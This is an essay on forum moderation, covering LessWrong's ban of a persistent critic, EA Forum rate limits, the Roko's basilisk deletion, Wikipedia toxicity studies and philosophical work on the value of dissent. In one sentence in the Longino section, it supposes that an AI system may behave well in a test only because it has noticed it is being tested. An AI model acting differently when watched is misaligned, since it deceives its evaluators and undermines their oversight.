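The limits helped the moderators mainly by letting them act on doubtful cases without months of hesitation. One moderator recalled that the team used to keep a growing pile of users who seemed to need some kind of intervention. Bans felt too harsh and messages took too long to write, so eventually somebody would give up and click "approve". Habryka stood by the limits as a whole, though the team had not measured whether they improved discussion. The limits took little of the moderators' time until Monroe's post, when the moderators had to explain what they had not explained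 at the start.

### A sudden limit after private deliberation

Moderators can take a long time to reach a decision that still surprises the user. In January 2026, the EA Forum's team indefinitely limited a user named Yarrow to two comments a week. Yarrow often disputed a view popular on the forum, that human-level AI would arrive soon.

Toby Tremlett said that the team had not taken the decision lightly and had written many internal documents about it. According to Yarrow, the first message from any moderator announced a temporary limit. Yarrow asked for examples of bad comments, and Tremlett had no time to provide them. By Yarrow's count, Tremlett sent three messages totaling 971 words, and the explanation for the limit changed from snarkiness to excessive literalness and defensiveness.

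Other users learned of the limit when Yarrow cited it as the reason for being unable to join a discussion. Tremlett acknowledged that it was unfair to leave Yarrow to tell them, and thought the team should probably go back to announcing such decisions. But Tremlett strongly disputed Yarrow's suggestion that the moderators wanted less criticism, and said they objected to how Yarrow disagreed with people and how much. As Tremlett remembered it, Yarrow had written almost a fifth of the words on the forum in one week, and the long comments took a lot of work to answer.

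One user who disagreed with Yarrow about AI thought the limit was unjustified, because Yarrow's opponents in those arguments had often behaved at least as badly. An infrequent poster thanked the moderators and said that such long, detailed exchanges discouraged people with little spare time. Tremlett told Yarrow that a full explanation might require a post like Habryka's on Achmiz, and there was no time to write one. Tremlett also borrowed part of Habryka's case against Achmiz, but a commenter objected that Achmiz's critics had complained about very short comments, almost the opposite problem.

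The limit stayed in place. The moderators had taken time to deliberate, but Yarrow had no chance to answer before they acted, and nobody else could examine the evidence. To everyone outside the team, the decision looked much like one that a moderator had made on their own authority.

### The post Yudkowsky deleted in 2010

LessWrong's best-known quick moderation decision was the deletion of a post in July 2010. In it, a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might have reason to punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. If that were right, reading the argument could put someone at risk. Yudkowsky rebuked Roko in the comments and deleted the post within about a day. He then banned discussion of the subject on the site.

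Yudkowsky later said that he did not think the argument worked. He was shocked that anyone who believed they had found an idea that harmed its readers would publish it, and he worried that somebody might devise a version that did work. Readers could not easily tell this motive from a dislike of criticism, because the text was gone and members were not free to discuss why.

The deletion made the post famous. Copies circulated elsewhere, and the idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In 2014 the online magazine Slate ran an article about it. Outsiders liked the story of a forum devoted to clear thinking that had apparently been frightened by a thought experiment, and many came to assume that its members believed the argument. The ban made this assumption harder to correct because members could not openly explain on their own site why they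 rejected the argument.

Deleting the post took Yudkowsky almost no time, but people at LessWrong were still answering questions about the decision years later. The ban lasted about five years, and by the time the moderators lifted it, the critics' version of the story was far better known than the original post. Nobody can know how many people would have read the post if Yudkowsky had left it up, though most forum arguments from 2010 have had very few readers since.

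## How can a critic who breaks no rule harm a forum?

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), written a year before he deleted Roko's post, Yudkowsky argued that moderators should act early. He thought good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves.

He describes a gradual decline. A thoughtful community attracts a "fool", whose comments make the conversation a little worse. The established members stay because they have invested in the community, but fewer good newcomers join. Then a second fool arrives, the two start talking to each other, and the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave. The damage is greater if the fool is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to correct them, because the corrections then take over the discussion.

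Yudkowsky first attributed the failure to act to naivety, but later blamed an egalitarian instinct against letting anyone gain too much power. He thought academics were especially prone to misjudge the problem because universities keep most people out and so can safely disapprove of censorship. He argued that an online forum has to stay fun because anyone can join or leave, and that moderators who wait until they are certain act too late.

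Yudkowsky based the essay on his own experience and named no community that died this way. He also thought that a community with truly abusive moderators was probably not worth saving, which is little help to members who value a forum and think its moderators have made a mistake. Davis pointed out in 2023 that Yudkowsky ends the essay by urging readers to downvote bad comments, because LessWrong, unlike the older communities, had a karma system. Arnold believed that Yudkowsky in 2009 would also have accepted permanent measures against longtime members. The ending fits Davis's reading better, but the essay doesn't rule out Arnold's.

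Yudkowsky's fool is also easier to recognise than a critic who is often right. To make his case against Achmiz, Habryka needed to explain how such a critic could do similar damage.

### The cost of an answer

Habryka guessed that a reply readers will accept takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment it answers. At that ratio, a critic who spends six minutes on each of ten questions would spend one hour in total, and the author would spend five hours replying. If the critic follows up each answer with another six-minute question, the totals rise to two hours for the critic and ten for the author. Habryka gave no measurements, and the ratio must vary a lot from one question to the next.

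Habryka compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests. The critic risks little, because he doesn't have to defend a position of his own and nobody minds if he stops replying, while authors usually feel responsible for answering. Habryka thought this imbalance did no harm among people who trust each other, but that a hostile critic could use it to wear down almost any author, however good the writing.

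Davis replies in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* that checking a claim is often easier than producing one, so anyone trying to understand other people's writing will ask questions that take less effort to ask than to answer. An honest author should welcome these questions, since each one either exposes a mistake or gives the author better grounds for confidence. On this view, a determined critic does quality control for the author, and readers can downvote the questions that aren't worth answering. Davis also doubts that authors lose standing to a critic when they leave a question unanswered. Thorough answers often earn high karma, while probing questions rarely do. Famous writers also have more critics than unknown writers do, and nobody thinks less of them for it.

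This shows that a question can be worth answering, but the author spends the hours while much of the benefit goes to readers. An author who cares about the truth might serve it better by spending those five hours on another post. A lot therefore depends on how many of the questions were good. Habryka wrote that in a healthy mathematics department, someone who kept asking easily answered questions in seminars would soon lose standing. Achmiz answered that the comparison held only if his own questions were easy to answer. He suggested looking up every comment in which he had asked for examples and counting how often anyone readily supplied them.

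Neither Habryka's announcement nor Davis's critique contains such a count. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because an author who gives no examples may have none or may not have had time to look for them.

### Curiosity or accusation

Habryka also complained that readers could take Achmiz's questions either as curiosity or as an accusation. An author who answers at length is told that the answer is inadequate, but if they ask what they are being accused of, they are told that it was only a question. In a seminar, people can usually tell which is meant from the speaker's tone of voice, and they remember who has done it before. Forum readers have only the text, and most don't stay long enough to notice a pattern.

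In Davis's example, an author mentioned having heard of some awful real-world cases. Achmiz asked for a few, adding that case studies would be instructive. Davis accepts that a reader might suspect Achmiz thought the author was bluffing. But the alternative was to accuse the author of bluffing, which would have been ruder and possibly false. The question let the author simply give examples, if they had any, instead of having to defend themselves.

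Habryka said he could have handled disdain if Achmiz had shown it openly. Davis doubts this because in July 2025, after Davis urged the moderators not to pander to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language in other threads would get Davis banned. Davis concludes that the moderators really object to negative opinions of the wrong people, however politely or rudely a critic expresses them. The warning doesn't prove that, since a moderator can consistently want critics to state their judgements openly and without abuse. But it does leave critics with a rather narrow range of acceptable tones.

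Habryka's guideline makes commenters partly responsible if a substantial share of readers consistently see a meaning in their comments that they deny intending. He concedes that whole groups, including his own, sometimes pretend to misunderstand. The guideline was supposed to spare moderators from proving what a critic intended, but they may still have to judge whether the offended readers are sincere.

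### Ignoring the questions

Habryka thinks that ignoring such a critic seldom works as a defence, because onlookers assume that an author who stays silent has no answer. He quotes Achmiz, who wrote in 2020 that an author who ignores a simple request for a definition or an example "should be interpreted as ignorant".

Davis objects that Achmiz clarified this the same day. Achmiz had said that the answer could just as well come from another reader or from the author's later work. In 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought useless, including his own.

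Davis still regards silence as some evidence that an author can't answer, and argues that no norm can change this. That is true, but the evidence gets weaker as the number of questions grows. If an author gets ten questions and has time for three, readers learn very little from the seven unanswered ones, though they may not notice how many questions there were. Habryka's conduct suggests that the pressure to answer is real. He had planned to spend at most ten hours answering comments on the ban and spent far more.

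### Votes and stamina

Habryka suspects that votes mislead authors about how much support a critic has. The critic's first comment is usually upvoted, because people rarely downvote questions. Fewer people vote on each further reply. About three levels down, he thinks, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few active users who take a strong interest in Achmiz. If the moderators abstain, the author sees the critic's replies upvoted and their own downvoted. If the moderators vote, the scores swing wildly, because everyone still voting has a strong vote. Either way, the author may mistake the views of a handful of people for the opinion of the forum.

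Habryka is not confident that this is what happens, since moderators look at individual votes only when they investigate abuse. They could test the idea without revealing how anyone voted by counting how many people vote at each depth. Achmiz offered a contrary example. One of his comments about the ban stood at −18, and he attributed the score to ten-point downvotes from two moderators. If he was right, a few votes did determine the score, but against the critic.

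Vote concentration also weakens Davis's advice to let readers downvote bad questions, because few readers may still be voting by the time a thread turns hostile. Habryka argued in 2023 that downvotes don't do enough anyway, because the author is still notified of the comment and the quarrel still tends to grow.

Habryka also thinks that in almost any online community, someone who stays polite and has several hours a day to spare can win a concession or establish a norm by outlasting everyone else. He therefore warns users who comment a lot that they are probably doing harm if moderators find few of their comments valuable. He accepts that it is sometimes right to press an evasive author on an important question.

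Davis has benefited from persistent criticism. Achmiz once rejected an analogy that Davis was fond of, and kept rejecting it over several rounds of email until Davis cut it. Davis thought the cut made the passage less engaging but clearer. But Davis had asked for the criticism, and could have ended the exchange at any point without an audience drawing conclusions from it.

### Many small offences

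In comments that Habryka reprinted, Arnold imagined rating bad behaviour from 0 to 10, with moderators punishing anything that reaches 3. A person who keeps behaving at 2.5 or 2.9 is never punished, yet the combined effect can become quite bad. Other people shrug off each instance, so anyone who objects to the pattern seems to be overreacting to the latest comment. The people who care enough to object anyway are often too upset to argue well.

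Arnold also had wider complaints in mind, writing in *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)* (2023) that both newcomers and respected regulars often complained about nitpicking comments on LessWrong that seemed to them to miss the point.

Anyone who adds up the small harms must also count the small benefits, and Arnold thought most of Achmiz's comments were good. The net effect could be good or bad. Davis argues that people on a discussion forum will often find each other's replies inadequate, and that it makes no sense to punish only Achmiz for doing so. This is a good argument against requiring commenters to let themselves be convinced, but it is weaker against a complaint about quantity, since Achmiz had written more than 4,500 comments.

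### Did authors leave?

One sign of this kind of damage would be authors writing less or publishing elsewhere. In a footnote to the announcement, Habryka claimed that many top authors had cited Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment. In a June 2025 reply that Sting quotes, Habryka had guessed that Achmiz discouraged more than half of the authors with over ten posts on which Achmiz had commented. Habryka named himself, Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, and added "dozens of others".

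Davis and Sting collected what authors had actually said.

| Author | Statement about Achmiz |
|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong because of him |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Sensed a sneer in comments on the site and thanked the moderators for the ban |
| DirectedEvolution | Named him as one of three people who made the site worse for them, but opposed site-wide bans on such grounds |
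| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions very off-putting in 2023, but had liked several of his comments by 2024 |
| philh | Found him often annoying and occasionally valuable |
| Gordon Seidoh Worley | Had good and bad experiences, including some good ones shortly before the ban |
| Jacob Falkovich | Wrote in 2018 that a negative impression had turned positive |
| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion and remembered no personal experience |

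Several of these people disliked Achmiz's comments, but only Sabien plainly said that Achmiz had kept him from publishing his own writing on the site. Sting excluded even that case, because Habryka had said that the conflict with Sabien played no substantial part in the decision. Van Nostrand was not a disinterested witness, because she had been a moderator and had given Achmiz his first warning. Davis tried to contact Yudkowsky but couldn't reach him.

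Habryka stood by the two names that Davis disputed. He recalled that Achmiz's name came up when he and Alexander discussed LessWrong's comment sections in about 2019, and he supposed that Alexander had forgotten. Alexander later told Davis that he didn't remember the conversation but basically trusted Habryka. Habryka called Falkovich's case complicated, because Falkovich had been frustrated with Achmiz before changing his mind.

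Davis argues that two bad examples out of so few make the unnamed dozens hard to believe. In probabilistic terms, a report that an author felt discouraged is strong evidence only if Habryka would rarely make such a report about an author who did not, so each mistaken report weakens the others. Neither Alexander's nor Falkovich's account supports the claim that Achmiz was a top reason for staying away, although Alexander's lapse of memory is not a denial and Falkovich may well have complained before 2018.

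Arnold was more specific in 2023, recalling seven complaints from users outside the moderation team who had at least 2,000 karma. One user had left LessWrong because of Achmiz, and three or four others said they took part less or avoided important kinds of conversation there. Arnold did not name them, and Achmiz objected that nobody could check whether a moderator had remembered or summarised private remarks fairly. That objection is reasonable, but people often complain privately because they don't want a public argument with the person concerned.

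Public testimony probably understates the problem because, as Sting noted, anyone who had left for good would not have commented on the announcement. In *sunwillrise's shortform*, sunwillrise listed prominent writers who had drifted away and suspected that Achmiz had helped push them out "in the aggregate", even if each thing he did was worthwhile. But it is just as easy to count departures that had nothing to do with the critic, and one farewell on the list turned out to be an April Fool's joke.

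Habryka has since said that no author's complaint was essential to the ban, and that he would have made the same decision without any from prominent authors. He had read enough of Achmiz's comments, and argued with him often enough, to judge the effects for himself. Davis replies that if these comments threatened the site, we should expect authors to complain, so an absence of complaints would be evidence against the threat. Davis is right, because although Habryka may well have reached his decision without the complaints, other people can't inspect his experience, and for them the testimony of authors is among the best evidence available. That testimony shows that Achmiz put some good authors off and that at least one published elsewhere, but it doesn't show that many did.

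### Evidence from other sites

Researchers have studied this question on a much larger scale on Wikipedia, which also depends on volunteers. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) examined all 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors, across six language editions. A machine classifier scored each comment on six kinds of offensiveness. A comment counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of them, meaning about eight in ten human raters would be expected to agree.

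For each editor who had received a toxic comment, the researchers counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after. They did the same for similarly active editors who had received a nontoxic comment, and subtracted one change from the other:

Δ = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after nontoxic − before nontoxic)

On the English Wikipedia, Δ was −1.2 days, based on 36,332 editors. The other editions ranged from −0.3 days in Italian to −1.9 in French, and all six results were statistically significant. The average loss was only about one day in a hundred, but it combines many editors who carried on as before with some who never came back.

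Newcomers were particularly vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who did not. Editors rarely quit after 100 edits, but at every stage the researchers could measure, they were more likely to quit after a toxic comment.

The study does not prove that the comments drove people away. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider quarrel could cause both the insult and the editor's withdrawal. The preprint's title, *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), was causal, but the journal version's title uses the more careful "are associated with". Editors have said in surveys that harassment made them stop contributing, which gives the causal reading some support.

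The result is harder to apply to someone like Achmiz. Many of the toxic comments contained ethnic slurs, and nobody accuses him of anything similar. The classifier scores wording, so it would presumably rate a polite request for examples as non-toxic, even if it were the fifth in a row. Such requests would fall into the comparison group, where activity did not drop significantly. But that group also included every other kind of inoffensive message, so the result doesn't show that these requests are harmless. When the researchers lowered the threshold, they still found a loss for every cut-off above 0.3, so the effect is not confined to the worst abuse, but even a mildly rude comment is different from a courteous one that an author dreads answering.

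*Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) compares Wikipedia discussions that ended in personal attacks with others that stayed civil. The discussions that ended in attacks were significantly more likely to have begun with a direct question or a sentence starting with "you", while greetings, thanks and hedged claims were more common at the start of the civil ones. This fits Habryka's view that pointed questions tend to lead to quarrels. However, editors may ask more direct questions when they already disagree, and the comparison doesn't show whether anyone stopped contributing.

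Research on programmers covers behaviour somewhat closer to what LessWrong's authors complained about. *Incivility in Open Source Projects* (2024) classifies the comments in 404 locked discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The most common kinds of incivility were bitter frustration, impatience and mockery. The paper cites earlier work linking incivility to lower contribution and abandoned projects, but locked discussions alone can't show how often similar remarks do no harm.

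*Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024) reports an experiment that gives better evidence of cause and effect, though on a narrower question. Supporters of the Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida saw either a civil or an uncivil comment and rated how willing they were to see more from its writer. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.38 after the civil comment and 2.42 after the uncivil one. Kishida's opponents reacted in much the same way. People evidently want to read less from a rude commenter, but this doesn't show that rudeness makes them stop writing on a site.

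LessWrong's moderators could test this more closely with the site's own records. They could match new authors whose first post drew a short, critical question with others whose similar posts drew other comments, then compare how many in each group posted again.

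## What does a research community lose when it removes a critic?

Habryka expected LessWrong to lose something by banning Achmiz. In his announcement, he described two ways an online community can decay. In what he called the LinkedIn attractor, members protect each other's reputations and avoid saying anything negative in public. In the sneer attractor, they tear things down without stating the problem, so each reader can fill in their own complaint. Habryka thought Achmiz's comments helped keep the forum from becoming like LinkedIn but also moved it towards sneering, which worried him more.

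Davis argues in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* that a forum can't have rigour without discomfort, because commenters can only force authors to argue well by pointing out whatever is wrong, however minor it seems to the author. Whether Davis is right depends on what critics do for a group, which philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied outside internet forums.

### Why researchers need critics

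The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), starts from the problem that data alone never settle which theory is right. Researchers rely on background assumptions to connect evidence with a hypothesis, so people with different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same result. If an AI system behaves well in a test, one researcher may conclude that it has good values, and another that it has noticed it is being tested. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so they need critics who don't share it.

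Longino gives four conditions for a community in which criticism can do this work:

1. There are recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Members take up criticism, which means that their beliefs change over time in response to it. Tolerating the critics is not enough.
3. There are public standards for judging theories and for deciding which criticism is relevant.
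4. Members have equal intellectual authority, so agreement does not come from power or from shutting out dissenting perspectives.

These conditions don't give anyone a right to unlimited attention. Longino says that equality does not require giving everyone the same authority on every matter, regardless of their record or training, and that public standards limit which criticisms a community has to answer. But a community may not arbitrarily exclude a point of view. On this account, a community loses most from a ban when nobody else on the forum would have made the same objections.

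LessWrong easily meets Longino's condition about venues for criticism. Her condition about uptake is harder to check, because members could let every critic stay and still learn nothing from them. Weighted voting fits poorly with her condition about equality, although she might accept it if the extra votes reflected a good record and not just popularity.

### Zollman's model of temporary disagreement

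Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who builds mathematical models of science, showed how a group can agree too early, using stomach ulcer research as his historical example. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

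In Zollman's model, each scientist chooses between two methods without knowing how often either one works. In every round, scientists use the method they currently think is better, share the number of successes with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their estimates. So an unlucky run of early results can make the whole group abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

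A scientist's starting belief about a method works like a record of imaginary past trials, with α successes and β failures. After seeing s real successes in n trials, the scientist expects the method to succeed at this rate:

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Suppose a new method works 60 percent of the time, and everyone knows that the old one works 50 percent of the time. Two scientists both initially expect the new method to work about 67 percent of the time, but one has α = 2 and β = 1, while the other has α = 20 and β = 10. Both then see two successes in ten trials. The first scientist's estimate drops to 4/13, or 31 percent, so that scientist gives up on the new method. The more stubborn scientist's estimate drops to 22/40, or 55 percent, so that scientist keeps testing and will probably discover that the new method is better.

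Zollman found that he could keep both methods in use for long enough either by limiting how much the scientists heard about each other's results or by giving them extreme beliefs that took a lot of evidence to shift. When he combined them, however, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to settle on the truth. Zollman concluded that a community should aim for transient diversity, a variety of views that lasts for a while and then gives way to agreement.

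The best arrangement depends on the details of such models, but temporary diversity helps in many of them. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving group decisions, including individual stubbornness and unreliable communication, work by maintaining this diversity. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that the same mechanisms do harm when they stop a community from quickly adopting a theory that works.

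Stubbornness can therefore be part of what makes a critic useful. But the stubborn scientists in Zollman's model run experiments and report the results, whereas a forum critic who only asks questions sustains doubt without adding data. The simulated scientists also never get tired of each other or leave, so the model omits the harm Habryka was trying to prevent.

The model also complicates the case against bans, because a banned critic can keep working elsewhere, and some separation between groups may even help preserve diversity. When Habryka set out his plans for the new LessWrong in 2017, he endorsed Salamon's argument that the community needed a single shared conversation. Zollman's result suggests that such a conversation has a drawback, since everyone hears the same early evidence. But separation helps only if the groups eventually read each other's work, and members may well stop reading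 a critic their moderators have banned.

### Can somebody else play the critic?

Moderators who value criticism but not a particular critic could ask someone more agreeable to raise the objections. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested something similar by comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who argue against a group on request.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes Nemeth's description of an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. They saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of their group, but the experimenters had programmed them in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In one condition, a third person agreed as well. In the other two, that person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked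 for a devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly prompted them to find more support for the view they already held, and did less than the sincere dissenter to make them consider alternatives. Both made the same arguments, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them.

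Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it mattered that participants hadn't known the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some participants learned that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some learned that the advocate disagreed with it, and some were told nothing. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate. In another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement within a group also did more than a devil's advocate to stop members from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

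Nemeth thinks people can come close to real dissent if they work at it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company whose staff choose a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and answer questions about it. A forum could commission posts like that, but it would be harder to get a volunteer to do the same in comments on dozens of other people's posts.

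These experiments measured how people think after a brief encounter with a dissenter. They did not test whether people would keep talking with the same dissenter after many conversations, which is what the forums' moderators mostly worry about.

### When dissent does harm

In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) argue that some dissent slows research down. Scientists may have to answer the same unhelpful objections repeatedly, or become afraid to study certain topics and to state their conclusions firmly. One of their examples is Michael Mann, a climate scientist who, with two colleagues, had published a graph showing a steep rise in twentieth-century temperatures. Two critics from outside climate science disputed the graph, using statistics that Biddle and Leuschner consider badly flawed. A US congressman then demanded Mann's funding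 sources, computer code and research history, and Mann called the demands "a major time sink".

These are much the same harms that Habryka attributed to Achmiz, but Biddle and Leuschner's criteria are a good deal narrower. They hold that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to inquiry if all four of these are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
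2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as lost profits, and shift risk to the public instead.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner contrast climate science with physics. Someone who attacks Einstein's account of simultaneity with bad methods is doing bad science, but physicists can ignore it because no powerful group will use it against them. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* revises the account to center on skewed science and effective publicity. On either view, a lone commenter with no money or press coverage doesn't look like much of a threat. But a forum gives such a person some reach, because the objection appears directly below the author's text. Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, points out possible risks to third parties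 who watch someone answer a bad challenge, and most forum readers are in that position.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such criteria work. Boaz Miller sets out their objections in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021). The criteria about producers miss two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent, because denying that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe goes against drug companies' interests. The criterion about standards is hard to apply, because scientists often disagree about whether someone has violated them. Miller notes that the missed cases don't strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never said that all harmful dissent meets their criteria, but he thinks these cases make the account much less useful.

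De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry about how people would use the criteria. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy "both misguided and dangerous". According to Katherine Furman's review of their book *The Fight against Doubt*, they argue that every criterion for excluding bad dissent would also exclude useful disagreement. A rule against critics with a financial stake, for instance, would exclude a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the industry. They think the public can cope with a lot of bad dissent as long as people trust mainstream scientists.

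The tobacco industry's denials are a standard example of harmful dissent, and they seem to have made some of the industry's opponents suspicious of their own allies. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Michael Siegel writes that he had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating the science. He says people accused him of taking tobacco money, and a prominent policy discussion list expelled him with a notice that called the decision "dictatorial (but perhaps benevolent)". This is only Siegel's side, and the list's manager may have had other complaints about his posts.

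AI safety researchers could easily make the same mistake with Biddle and Leuschner's criteria. Dismissing a real danger from AI would be disastrous, AI companies benefit from doubts about the danger, and the public would bear much of the risk. Anyone who doubts the danger therefore comes close to meeting three of the four criteria before making an argument. The verdict would then depend on whether the sceptic had violated the field's standards, and the judges would often be people who disagree with the sceptic.

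Miller's proposed fix is partly useful to moderators. Among other conditions, he asks whether dissenters have set a standard of evidence that makes certain results very unlikely to appear. In his example, nearly all the ladybugs that ate an industry researcher's genetically modified corn died within eight days. In a second experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. A forum critic who sets a standard that no answer could meet does something similar.

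In a 2020 review of *The Fight Against Doubt*, Jesús Zamora Bonilla objects that people don't need exact criteria to judge dissent. He argues that they judge social situations well enough by comparing them with familiar ones, and could judge dissent the same way. This resembles Habryka's preference for case law and has the same weakness, because the familiar cases will be the ones the moderators remember and interpret.

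### Two critiques that people welcomed

Defenders of LessWrong can point to critics whom its members rewarded. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained there why he did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Karnofsky argued that even an AI with a carefully designed goal would be extremely dangerous. He thought the institute had neglected the option of building AI as a tool that gives answers and leaves people to act on them, and he saw little in its record to justify confidence. Members upvoted the post heavily, and Yudkowsky wrote a long reply.

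Christiano's June 2022 response to *AGI Ruin* became one of the highest-scoring posts in the forum's history. He agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe but listed more than twenty disagreements. One was that Yudkowsky kept confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from earlier failures.

The two posts are good evidence that LessWrong's members don't simply punish attacks on their founder or his institute. Karnofsky later prioritized risks from AI, so a forum that drives out a critic may also lose a future ally.

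But both men would have found readers anywhere. Karnofsky advised donors, and Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI. They wrote long, orderly posts in terms that members already used, and neither spent years questioning other authors in the comments. We can infer little from their success about how the forum would treat an unknown person who made the same objection in two irritable paragraphs. Hardly anyone would remember that post if it had been ignored, so a list of famous critiques will always make a forum look more open than it is. Likewise, the EA Forum reconsidered its ban of dstudioscode because well-known researchers had objected.

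A high score isn't the uptake that Longino asks for, either. Members can upvote a critique because it is well written, or because they are proud to belong to a forum that welcomes criticism, and still not change their beliefs.

### Judging methods but not conclusions

During the argument over the 2024 rate limits, Habryka said that he had the authority to enforce LessWrong's shared way of reasoning, but not his own opinions on particular questions. He asked users to complain if moderators ever restricted someone for an opinion reached by sane methods.

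There are good reasons for the principle. Longino's conditions require public standards, and without them moderators would have little to rely on except their own views. The principle also protects people who reach unpopular conclusions, as long as they argue in the expected way.

Dissenters, however, often dispute the expected way of arguing. Longino notes that many scientists and philosophers prefer simple theories, which explain things with few kinds of entity. Some feminist critics of science prefer theories that treat different kinds of things as equally real rather than reducing them to one basic kind. Habryka's list of people for whom LessWrong is probably the wrong place includes those "averse to breaking things down into mechanistic and reductionist terms". A biologist who shares the feminist critics' preference might well fit that description without having broken any rule of biology.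 Similarly, an engineer who thinks arguments about superintelligence are worthless until someone can test them rejects a method that much early AI safety work relied on.

Longino says that a community's standards must be open to criticism, which creates a puzzle if only criticism that meets the standards deserves an answer. In *What counts as relevant criticism?*, Lari (2024) resolves a related puzzle about a community's goals by separating two kinds of discussion. Critics should accept the community's goals in ordinary scientific debate, but may challenge them in debate about the science itself. Moderators could apply the same idea to methods by enforcing the usual methods under research posts while protecting a place where anyone can criticize them. LessWrong allows posts with such criticism, but moderators can make them hard to find, as Habryka did when he unlisted Sting's question.

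This division would not have settled the dispute with Achmiz, because he applied his standards of rigour in comments on other people's posts. When he asked an author for an example, he was making an ordinary request and also insisting that authors should have examples. Davis complains that Habryka describes Achmiz dismissing authors' answers as inadequate but never asks whether they were inadequate, which is a serious gap in Habryka's argument. Moderators have to judge the subject under discussion to tell a stubborn refusal to understand from a correct objection, which means judging conclusions too.

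### Telling dissent from disruption

No test will sort every case, but moderators could ask these questions before they sanction a critic:

1. Would we object to the same behaviour from someone who agreed with us?
2. Does the criticism address something the author claimed, and would a good answer help readers?
3. Could any realistic answer satisfy the critic?
4. Would anybody else raise this objection if the critic left?
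5. Could we solve the problem by limiting how much the critic writes, or where, and leave the objection in place?

The 2018 thread under *Zetetic Explanation* is a good test case. In the post, Hoffman complained that schools don't teach the kinds of skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz replied "Hm.", a cryptic way of suggesting that fantasy fiction is a poor guide to teaching real skills. Hoffman also said that his explanation of yeast let readers make hard cider from apples, and Achmiz cited cider-making instructions according to which simple methods give poor results.

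Achmiz's objection was dissent. It concerned Hoffman's own claim, readers could check it, and anyone about to make cider would want to know about it. It is hard to imagine the moderators minding if a friend of theirs had posted the same instructions. Nobody can say whether another reader would have posted them if Achmiz had kept quiet.

It is less clear whether any answer would have satisfied him. Hoffman had written that a good explanation should leave people competent, or at least with "an idea of how you'd learn" to be. Making bad cider suggests a reader isn't competent, but the reader may still have a fair idea of what to learn next. The two men might have agreed on that, but according to Habryka, Hoffman gave up in frustration and intended to delete similar threads in future.

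The disruption came mostly from the length of the argument. A cap of three comments per person would have kept the cider objection and prevented most of the quarrel, though it might also have excluded the long comment by Achmiz that Habryka praised at the time. The thread gave moderators a reason to limit how much Achmiz wrote there, but not to stop him from making the argument. To justify a site-wide ban, they would have to ask the same questions about a fair sample of his other threads.

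## Can limits short of a ban do the work?

In the spring of 2023, Arnold proposed making rate limits LessWrong's main moderation tool. He thought moderators should enforce decisions with the least force that works, and he was reluctant to act at all when his only option was a full ban. A limit can cover one thread or the whole site and last an hour or months. But some users had told the team that a limit felt like a ban, and one complained that he would have had more freedom with a new account. Arnold said he might change his mind if it turned out that most people would rather leave than stay as second-class citizens.

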